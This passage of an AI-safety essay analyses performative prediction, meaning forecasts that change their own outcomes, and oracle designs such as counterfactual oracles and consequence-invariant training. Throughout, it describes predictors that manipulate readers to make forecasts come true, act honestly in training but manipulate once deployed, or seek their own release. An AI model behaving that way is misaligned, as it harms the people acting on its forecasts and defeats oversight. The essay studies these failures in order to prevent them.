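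*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal way to tell such cases apart. A causal influence diagram has a node for each relevant quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effects, with the system's decision and reward nodes marked. For a question-answering system, the main nodes are the answer, the state of the world and the reward. Arrows run from the answer and the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether they match. If people read the answer in time to act on it, another arrow runs from the answer to the world.

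They define a system as having an incentive to control something if controlling it would raise the highest reward the system could expect. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, leaving aside observations that are useless for the decision. The state of the world always leads to the reward, so even the sepsis score would do better in training if it could make the patients more predictable, but it can't, because no arrow runs from its answers to its labels. The share-price forecaster's diagram does have that arrow, so the forecaster has the means as well as the incentive.

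The theorem is more useful for ruling an incentive out than for confirming one. If the path is missing, no choice of probabilities can create the incentive, but a path that is present shows only that some choice would create it, and the real probabilities may not. Ruling an incentive out is also only as reliable as the diagram, and people can easily forget to draw an arrow.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a deployed system with frozen weights receives no reward but still acts as if it were optimising its training reward. A predictor trained on old records therefore keeps answering as if its answers had no effect, even when they do, while one trained on outcomes it helped to shape keeps whatever habits scored well. This is a modelling assumption, not a theorem, but it explains why a proof about a static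 system still has to cover how the system was trained.

### A forecast that is false, influential and best-scoring

Suppose a system publishes a forecast p of the probability that a troubled bank will fail within a month, and depositors react to it. The reaction function f(p) is the probability of failure once p is public. Take f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that 30 per cent of such banks fail after a forecast of 0 and 80 per cent fail after a forecast of 1. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. Here that requires p = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the only solution is p = 0.6.

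Now suppose that training tries out different forecasts, waits to see which banks fail, and keeps the forecast with the best average score.

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Infinite |

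Lower scores are better. The average quadratic score is 0.3 − 0.1p, so a forecast of 1 scores best. That forecast is false, since a fifth of the banks survive, and harmful, because 80 banks in every 100 fail, compared with 60 under the self-consistent forecast. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a certain forecast that turns out wrong, so the best-scoring forecast is about 0.82. It still overstates the risk by 11 percentage points and causes 11 extra failures per 100 banks.

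This happens because the quadratic score is the sum of two parts, (p − q)² and q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. A small change in p from the self-consistent forecast adds almost nothing to the first part, because the square of a small number is tiny. But it changes the second part at a rate of f′(p)(1 − 2q), where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. At 0.6 this rate is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2), or −0.1, so a slightly higher forecast scores better. The self-consistent forecast can be best only if readers don't react near that point or the event has an even chance.

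The distortion shrinks quickly as the reaction to the forecast weakens. If f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.6, but the best report is about 0.63 and the true probability rises only to 0.607.

The distortion can also make forecasts falsely reassuring. Suppose that a high forecast brings in a rescuer, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is still 0.6, but the best-scoring report is 0.575, which makes a rescue less likely and raises the true probability of failure to about 0.61. The gain in score is tiny, but training on enough cases could still push the predictor towards the lower report. It would then understate a danger that its warnings help to prevent.

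### What better scoring rules can fix

The bank example is typical. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves two results about strictly proper scoring rules, which are proper rules with no ties for the best report. First, under any such rule and for any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one, yet some false report scores better. The reaction can be mild, with a slope always below 1. Second, if a smooth reaction function is chosen at random from a broad class, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores best.

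They did find limits on the size of the error that a proof could use. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the best report differs from the true probability by at most the maximum slope of f times the report's distance from one half. In the bank example, this limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. If someone could show that the slope never exceeds 0.1, the error would be at most 5 points, and no forecast could move the probability of failure by more than 10 points. Showing that would require predicting how depositors behave, and the scoring rule doesn't help with that.

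If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the slope, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But under that rule, the penalty for a small misreport may be exponentially larger when the true probability is near two-thirds than when it is near one half, so a system trained with it might be much less accurate where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

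To see how large the errors might be, they ran 1,000 simulations of forecasts over five outcomes, each with a randomly generated linear reaction function. In the 948 that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report under the quadratic score and the true probabilities was 0.10. Real readers may not react like these random functions, so the result mainly shows that large errors can occur without a contrived example.

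### Retraining on past data

Developers usually fit a model to recent records, release it, collect new records and fit it again. Few search for the forecast that scores best once readers have reacted to it. Suppose the first version of the bank system always forecasts 0. The failure rate in its records is 0.3, so the next version forecasts 0.3. The failure rate then rises to 0.45, then to 0.525, and the forecasts approach 0.6. If the first version had forecast 1, the later forecasts would have been 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, falling toward 0.6.

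Retraining chooses the p that scores best on records from the previous forecast, so it compares p with f(old p) and ignores how depositors will react to the new number. The search in the table compares p with f(p) and therefore rewards the reaction. Even when retraining never rewards influence, the forecasts it produces can still influence outcomes a great deal. In this example, the failure rate doubles from 30 to 60 per cent although no step of retraining favoured failures.

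Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that it converges to a single stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, under three conditions:

- The loss (the error that training minimises) is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data change.
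- The reaction is weak, meaning that a change in the parameters moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times as much, with ε smaller than γ/β.

The distance to the stable model after each round is then at most εβ/γ times the distance before it. Later papers call this ratio ρ. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 and each round halves the distance. After six rounds, a forecast that started at 0 is within 0.01 of the stable forecast, 0.6.

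Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, the model can jump back and forth between two extremes forever, no matter how weak the reaction is. They also proved that the stable model and the best-scoring model are close together when reactions are weak. For the bank system, their upper bound on the gap between the two forecasts is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.4.

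Many real reactions break the third condition, because people often act when a forecast passes a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Without distancing, many infections always occur. No forecast is therefore correct, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1.

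Neural networks do not meet the first condition either, because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the network's predictions rather than directly on its weights. This also fits the bank example, where depositors see only the forecast.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once reactions are strong enough to push ρ even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a linear reaction. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, so a simple search is enough for a single number such as the bank forecast.

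Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the developer alternate between models. They prove that, however people react, any learning method produces a stable mixture of models if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Their companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a developer must release to find such a mixture. It also shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model.

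A stable mixture is much weaker than an honest forecast. In the Covid example, a system could alternate between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Infections would surge in exactly half of the periods, and the average quadratic score of 0.26 would be close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored on the same records. But a surge would follow every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51, so anyone who relied on a single forecast would be badly misled.

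Developers can also force convergence by adding a penalty for large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that with a linear reaction, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge no matter how strong the feedback is, as long as part of the outcome, such as the 0.3 in the bank example, does not depend on the model. But the penalty makes the forecasts less accurate. Adding the square of the forecast to the loss would make the bank system settle at 0.2, when the true probability of failure after that forecast is 0.4. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the self-consistent forecast from the distorted one, but if the bank system published its output uncorrected, it would report half the true probability.

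Even without such a penalty, convergence is weak evidence that the result is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stable predictions that match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation between cases.

### Selection among versions

Developers often train several versions of a system and keep the one that performs best in use. This brings back the reward for influence that retraining avoided. If one version forecasts 0.6 for some banks and another forecasts 0.7 for a separate but similar group, their average quadratic scores will be 0.24 and 0.23, where lower is better. If the developer keeps the better version and repeats the comparison with slightly higher and lower forecasts, the forecast will end up at 1, even though the developer never intended to cause a bank failure.

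*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning algorithms respond to such rewards. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that an algorithm's own outputs cause. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

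In their first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the random variation from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but makes later predictions easier. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the current error, passed the test because they hardly ever accepted the extra error to make later predictions easier.

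The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often gave up current accuracy to make later predictions easier. This failure became more common as populations grew and replacements became more frequent.

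The second test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by half a point and raises it in the next by one point. The algorithm counts only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. Simple learners behaved as expected, but learners under population-based training often cooperated.

Selection is not the only thing that can produce cooperation in this game. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, has no selection step, but it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so the rewards earned by earlier cooperation raised its estimate of the value of cooperating now. Someone checking a training method therefore can't clear it merely because it optimizes only the present reward.

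Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site over 20 trials. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed the audience faster and the readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, selection produced less change than ordinary training, so a test on a weak early version could be falsely reassuring. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

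The experiments used very small learners in environments that the researchers had designed so that a learner could do better by influencing outcomes. They show that changing the training procedure, without changing the loss, can turn a harmless learner into one that seeks influence. They cannot show how often this happens in commercial systems, where influencing people may be harder to learn than predicting them.

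### The dispute over accurate predictors

AI safety researchers have debated on internet forums whether a sufficiently accurate predictor would become a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences and is therefore an agent. Those who think it would argue that, to answer hard questions well, a predictor must learn general skills, such as deciding which inputs deserve attention and which calculations to run first. Training shapes all these decisions to serve accuracy. On this view, if the system later becomes able to make its forecasts come true by manipulating readers, or to get more computing power by breaking into the machine it runs on, using that ability would be a natural extension of the decisions it already makes to improve accuracy.

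The reply is that developers instead fit a model to past observations and then apply it to new ones. The fitting procedure holds the data fixed and does not calculate how a change in the weights would change the world. If part of a network began to distort one forecast to make later ones easier, the distortion would increase the current error, and the next adjustment would weaken that part. The later benefit would not strengthen it, because the calculation does not include that benefit.

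Defenders of the original argument reply that a capable network could predict honestly during training on old data, where manipulation is impossible, and begin to manipulate only once people read its answers. A harmless network with the same outputs on the training data would have the same training error, so no one could use that data to tell the two apart.

The sceptics accept this, but they want a reason to expect training to produce the manipulative network in particular. A network that predicts well in training and crashes on its first day of use would also have a perfect training record, and nobody expects gradient descent to produce one. The sceptics also doubt that training could reach the manipulative network step by step, since an early, clumsy version would sometimes mistake training for real use, make a manipulative forecast, and lose accuracy.

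The sceptics are right that fitting to fixed labels does not reward influence, and the first test by Krueger and colleagues supports them. But such fitting does not penalise influence either, so the error gives no reason to prefer a harmless network over a manipulative one with the same error. The point about clumsy early versions is a plausible guess about how training proceeds, and neither side offered a theorem. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments were also far too simple to recognise when training had ended, so their good behaviour is no evidence about a network that could. Ruling out the manipulative network requires a separate argument about which of the many low-error networks training is likely to find.

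### Hidden loops in a training process

LawZero's proof assumes that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Inspecting the loss function is not enough to confirm this, because the reward may come from the choice of data, the decisions people make between versions, or the source of the labels.

Retraining on outcomes is the easiest loop to spot. A judge can check whether any training records date from when earlier versions were in use. If so, the records contain people's reactions to those versions, and what looks like a fact about the world may be an effect of the predictor. Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of the reaction from three consecutive versions. The bank forecasts rose by 0.15, from 0.3 to 0.45, and then by 0.075, to 0.525. Dividing the second change by the first gives the slope of 0.5. This works only if the reaction is linear and nothing else, such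 as interest rates, changed in the meantime.

A version of this loop arises in language models without anyone setting it up, because developers train them on internet text, which now includes a great deal of text by earlier models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found in experiments that repeated training on generated text changed the quality, diversity and political lean of the models' writing. The political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the lean of the original human text. A developer may therefore call a model's training data "past observations" even though part of it is the output of earlier models.

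Selection by live results is harder to find because it often happens in meetings rather than in code. A company may test two versions on different customers and keep the more accurate one, tune the learning rate to improve last month's figures, or withdraw a release whose scores fell. Customers can select this way too, as when a hospital buys the risk score with the best record. In the earlier radiotherapy example, a buyer who compared AUCs would have preferred the release that caused deaths. A judge needs a list of every decision that favored the released version over its rivals, along with the figures people used to make each one. Selecting on scores from live use can reward influence over outcomes, but selecting on scores from records that predate all the candidates cannot, because no candidate could have affected those records.

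Training on user approval creates a feedback loop even for questions about facts nobody can change. The date of a battle is fixed, but the training label is the user's rating, which the user gives after reading the answer. In the influence diagram, a path runs from the answer through the user's mind to the reward. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. The preference for sycophantic answers in later experiments shows that a system can also raise its ratings more simply, by agreeing with the user.

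The loop gets stronger when training counts approval over a long period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared recommenders on simulated users. A system that learned to maximise engagement over time scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that optimised only the next response, but it did worse on the researchers' measures of unwanted changes in preferences. Rating each answer separately removes the reward for changing what the user will want next week, but still rewards the answer's effect on the user before the rating, and that effect may take only a few seconds.

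## Removing the reward for influence

Training rewards influence when a predictor's answers can change the labels used to score them. Developers can remove this reward in two main ways. They can score only answers that nobody reads, as in the counterfactual oracle, or exclude from training any signal that depends on the answers' effects, which LawZero calls consequence-invariant training. Under both designs, people still read and react to the released answers, so neither prevents accidental harm.

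### Scoring only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is a superintelligent agent that maximises its reward. They also supposed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would bring the highest reward of all. An ordinary oracle of this kind would always give that answer. They proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive.

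1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to erase it. The chance of erasure is small.
2. If the answer survives, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the answer.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

Manipulating readers now earns no reward, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever people read the answer and depends on the answer only when nobody does.

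For the proof, let E be the event that the answer is erased, and F the quantity in question. The expected reward is the probability of E times the expected score given E. The answer cannot affect the probability of E, because erasure is decided at random, and it cannot affect F when E happens, because nobody reads it. It can therefore change the expected reward only by matching F more or less closely, and under a proper scoring rule the expected score is highest when the answer is the expected value of F given E.

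In the earlier bank example, the probability of failure after a published forecast p was 0.3 + 0.5p, and a forecast of 1 had the best average quadratic score. If an erased forecast has the same effect as a forecast of 0, 30 per cent of the banks fail and the average score is (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is best at p = 0.3. A forecast of 1 now scores 0.70, worse than the 0.21 for the honest forecast.

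Armstrong (2019) found in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the scheme also works for a plain sequence predictor, so it doesn't depend on treating the oracle as an agent with a reward.

Unlike training on old records, random erasure can reveal a network that manipulates only once people read its answers, because the scored questions come from live use and look just like the others. If 1 per cent of answers are erased and a network gives 100 manipulative ones, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them counts against it. This protection ends when training does, because a static system no longer learns. A network that could recognise the end of training could then manipulate without penalty.

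Learning is slow because only erased answers are scored. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, getting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, or nearly three years at 100 questions a day. Raising the rate to 10 per cent cuts the number of questions to 10,000, but users then lose one answer in ten. Someone must also find out what happened in the erased cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer.

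### What happens when people read the answer

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the bank example, it reports a 0.3 probability of failure, and publishing that number raises the probability to 0.45. The published forecast is therefore 15 percentage points too low. The design removes the oracle's reward for causing failures, but 15 more banks in every 100 still fail than if the forecast had stayed hidden.

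Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same error by training a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the public saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

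This kind of error can be useful in a warning. In the earlier example of a bank that a high forecast might save, the probability of failure was 0.9 − 0.5p. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.9, a rescuer would step in, and the probability would fall to 0.45. The forecast would be badly wrong as a prediction, but it would give the rescuer the correct probability of failure without help.

Erasing a forecast can itself change what happens. Depositors who are used to seeing a forecast every week may become alarmed when one is missing. If 40 per cent of banks fail after a missing forecast, the oracle learns to report 0.4, which is neither the failure rate when forecasts are published nor the rate in a world without an oracle. Operators can also introduce bias by counting accidentally lost forecasts as erasures. If their computers tend to crash during market turmoil, the scored cases will include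 too much turmoil.

One reply is to show people a simpler oracle's output in place of the missing answer, as Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein suggest in an AI Alignment Forum post comparing several kinds of oracle. If the simpler oracle always published 0.5, the main oracle would learn to report 0.55. Readers would see no gap, but the main oracle's answer would depend on which replacement the developers picked, and the main oracle must have no influence over that choice.

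### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators to put a question whose answer was erased to a second oracle. If people read the second oracle's answer, the first oracle is scored in a world where people have seen a forecast. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would obey this rule, because operators want answers and would probably rephrase the question and ask again.

Separate companies can cause the same problem even if each follows its own rules. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles on the same banks, each erases 1 per cent of its answers independently, and depositors react to whichever forecast they can see. When one firm's answer is erased, depositors still see the other's 99 per cent of the time. If each oracle learns from the cases where its own answer was erased, their forecasts settle at about 0.594. An ordinary forecaster retrained on its own published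 forecasts would settle at 0.6, so erasure makes almost no difference.

The result is worse if both oracles are copies of one network and a developer keeps the version with the best scores. Each version then affects its own labels, because one copy's published answers influence the outcomes used to score the other. A forecast of 1 has an average quadratic score of about 0.21, against 0.24 for the forecast of 0.594. Lower is better, so selection again favours bank failures.

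The firms could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that all forecasts about a bank disappeared together. But every firm with a similar oracle would have to take part. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the only safe version is an oracle that predicts a world in which oracles cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train one. Its answers would also be less useful, because that world would be very different from ours.

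The automatic scorer is another weak point. The proof assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scorer, but even an erased answer still reaches it. The forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the question of how anyone could secure such a scorer against a superintelligence. The risk is probably small if the scorer only subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a recorded outcome. It is much larger if the scorer is a language model that reads an essay.

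### Erasure inside the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which the oracle displays every answer. The oracle learns a model of the world from ordinary observations, in which people read its answers. It then makes a copy of the model and alters it so that people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would be most accurate in the altered copy and displays that answer in the real world. As long as answers have no effect in the altered copy, the oracle cannot improve its expected accuracy by manipulating readers.

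This avoids losing answers but makes learning harder, because the oracle must predict what happens after people see a blank screen, and its records may not include such a case. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little as a blank screen would.

In the bank example, erased forecasts allow a more precise estimate of the failure rate when no one reads the forecast. Suppose the records cover 1,000 banks with a published forecast of 0.5 and 1,000 with a forecast of 0.7. Extending a straight line back to a forecast of 0 would estimate that rate to within about 13 percentage points either way (a 95 per cent interval). Observing 1,000 banks with erased forecasts would estimate it to within 3 points, without assuming that the reaction follows a straight line. Holtman's design also remains vulnerable to the influence of other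 oracles, since people in the altered copy may consult a second one when the first shows a blank screen.

### Limiting the possible answers

The second design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* restricts what the oracle can say without changing its reward. The operators list permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange, and check that none could lead to the oracle's release. If they cannot check every answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Because the oracle can give only permitted answers, the guarantee follows once the operators show that those answers are safe, which is the only difficult step.

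An oracle limited to two answers can still be dangerous if people react to them. Suppose the bank oracle may say only "will fail" or "will survive", and depositors treat these as failure probabilities of 1 and 0. A bank then fails 80 per cent of the time after "will fail" and survives 70 per cent of the time after "will survive". An oracle rewarded for being right therefore says "will fail", which leads to 50 more failures per 100 banks than "will survive" would.

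Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, a property they call "top answer preserving". The bank question lacks this property, since "will survive" is the better answer if nobody hears it. Checking for the property requires knowing how people would react to each answer, which the short list was partly meant to make unnecessary.

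Short answers can also combine into a dangerous one. If messages of five bits are safe, two oracles could each supply half of a ten-bit answer, which allows 1,024 possible answers instead of 32. If the operators can check the halves only after joining them, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to score each answer and end that oracle's run before asking for the next. A single oracle must likewise maximize only its current reward, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

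Reading every answer lets people score the oracle on questions with no obvious correct answer. For example, a funder who asks the oracle which research project is most promising could fund its choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This reward depends entirely on what the answer caused, so consequence-invariant training rules it out.

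### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues first state their rule informally. The training objective, the way training updates the weights, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour or disfavour a predictor because of what deploying its answers did, is expected to do, or ought to do. The rule therefore excludes simulated consequences as well as real ones.

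LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The footballer could be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The rule is meant to ensure that training never rewards the equivalent of playing badly.

The predictor may still learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues train it on questions about what would follow if the system released a given answer. In the bank example, one question might be "if the system released a forecast of 0.4, how likely would the bank be to fail?", and the correct answer is 0.5. The question fixes the released number, so the predictor cannot improve its score by changing it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem. Training data can directly show only what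 followed released forecasts, the same difficulty Holtman's oracle had with blank screens. The scaffold then selects which forecast to release, as the next section discusses.

If people later observe what a released answer caused, developers can add the observation to the data for a new version, but they must not use it to adjust the current version or to decide which of several versions to keep.

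### The stop-gradient construction

An objective can follow the rule by using a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when training computes weight updates. Training still uses the quantity's value but doesn't adjust the weights in order to change it.

In the bank example, a stop-gradient on the probability of failure removes the reward for raising the forecast above 0.6, so training stays at 0.6 instead of moving towards 1. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, proved that only self-consistent forecasts are stable under this kind of training if the scoring rule is strictly proper. If the slope of the reaction function is below 1 at such a forecast, training that starts close enough and takes small steps will reach it.

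Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes already works this way. However, Treutlein and Hudson point out that searching over learning algorithms and ranking them by their total error in live use would bypass the stop-gradient.

LawZero uses the stop-gradient for a different purpose. The first part of its suggested objective fits the predictor's beliefs about the past, including the causes of past events, to the dataset. The second part makes the predictor's forecasts agree with those beliefs, while the stop-gradient holds the beliefs constant. Suppose the records show that depositors panic easily. Without the stop-gradient, training might weaken the predictor's belief that they do, because bank failures are easier to forecast if depositors are calm.

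Bengio and colleagues have not shown that this construction meets their formal definition of invariance. In practice, it may also fail to isolate the beliefs fully from the forecasts. If one network holds both, any change to the shared weights that improves the forecasts can change the beliefs too, even though the stop-gradient removes the direct route.

### Shuffling the future

The formal definition tests whether training treats equally likely futures alike. Suppose a regulator will draw lots tomorrow to decide which of two banks, Ash or Birch, to inspect. Each possible world in which the lot falls on Ash can be paired with a world that has the same past, but in which the lot falls on Birch and everything that follows is changed to match. Swapping the worlds in each pair is a shuffle. In general, a shuffle rearranges possible worlds one for one, leaves the past unchanged, and preserves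 every prior probability. The past includes the training data and everything that could have caused them. The released answers always belong to the future.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea at three levels:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probability to a question and to its shuffled version, for every shuffle. It must give Ash and Birch the same chance of inspection.
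- An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives the same score to a predictor and to the predictor obtained by shuffling all its answers.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the step between their shuffled versions.

They prove that the posterior, the ideal that training aims at, has the property. Write σ for a shuffle, D for the dataset, and y and x for the event and the condition in a question. By definition,

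Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The dataset lies in the past, so the shuffle leaves it unchanged and we can replace D with σD. The top and bottom of the fraction are then prior probabilities of shuffled events. A shuffle preserves prior probabilities, so we can remove σ from both without changing their values. The fraction therefore equals P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is Pₙ(y | x).

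The property does not guarantee accuracy, because a predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything has it. A half-trained network almost certainly lacks it, since its errors will favour some futures over others by chance. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the objective and the training process, not of every predictor produced during training.

### A random walk that forecasts can steer

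Their main example shows that invariance can rule out influence that accuracy cannot. A marker starts at position 0 on a line and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, the system publishes the probability of a move to the right. If the published probability is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so whoever chooses the forecasts can use them to steer the marker.

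For instance, the system could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever it is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. These forecasts would pass any accuracy check.

One shuffle turns every possible history into its mirror image by reversing the random element in each step and replacing each published forecast with its complement, so that 75 per cent becomes 25. This shuffle preserves the prior if the prior makes all published forecasts equally likely. An invariant predictor must then give a move to the right from position 3 the same probability as a move to the left from position −3. At position 0, it must forecast exactly 50 per cent.

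| Forecasting rule | Chance of a move right at −3 | At 0 | At +3 | Passes the mirror test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The rule that steers to +5 fails because it pushes right on both sides of zero. The same reasoning rules out an objective that rewards such steering. If the objective gave a bonus to predictors that bring the marker to +5 but none to equally accurate predictors that bring it to −5, the mirror shuffle would change their scores, so the objective would not be invariant. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue informally that the formal condition excludes the standard ways of breaking the informal rule, but how the two relate in general is still an open question.

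In a second example, the positions form a circle and a random draw after deployment sets where the marker starts. A shuffle can rotate the starting point, so an invariant predictor cannot distinguish the positions or drive the marker to any particular one.

### The limits of the symmetry

The table also shows the first limit that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the test doesn't prevent steering toward a target that the shuffle leaves in place. The mirror leaves 0 in place, so the mirror test allows steering to 0.

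The mirror test also allows steering away from 0, which could matter more for safety. Suppose harm occurs when the marker gets 100 places from the start in either direction. This takes 10,000 steps on average with forecasts of 50 per cent, but only about 200 with the rule in the last row. The test stops the predictor from favouring one extreme over the other, but not from moving the marker quickly to one of them. Other shuffles might exclude this rule, but someone would have to find them.

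If the past settles a future event, no shuffle can move that event, and invariance places no constraint on it. Most real cases fall in between. If the prior gives a bank a 30 per cent chance of failure, a shuffle cannot swap failure with survival, because survival is more likely. It could swap failure with an equally likely part of survival, such as survival combined with a certain pattern of coin tosses. But this constrains the predictor only if it can be asked about both events. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and do not analyse it.

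The protection that invariance gives also depends on the prior. In the random walk, the mirror shuffle works because the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system steering to +5, the posterior would predict that outcome and still count as consequence-invariant, because the proof applies to any prior. Anyone judging such a guarantee therefore has to examine the prior as well as the training code.

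The property is hard to test for, because a tester can detect a violation from a predictor's answers only after finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events, and such shuffles may be very complicated. Bengio and colleagues accept that their requirement is strong and may need relaxing, but they think it should be possible to design an objective that meets it by definition. The mix of training questions would also have to stay the same under every shuffle, so developers could not ask about one future more often than about its shuffled version.

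Ordinary neural networks would probably fail the formal test even with such an objective. When training corrects a network's answer to one question, it also changes the network's answers to similarly worded questions. A shuffle can turn two similar sentences into two very different ones, so the shuffled network would learn differently.

If the starting weights favour no direction, perfectly invariant training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers to +5 as one that steers to −5, but every training run could still produce one of the two. LawZero's safety bound therefore needs a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

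### Consequence-blind oracles

Hudson and Treutlein had earlier described a stronger property, calling an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. Consequence-blindness concerns how the finished oracle selects its answers, whereas consequence-invariant training is a way of producing an oracle.

An oracle can make counterfactual predictions without being blind in this sense. Hudson and Treutlein compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still pick an answer to impress friends in the real world.

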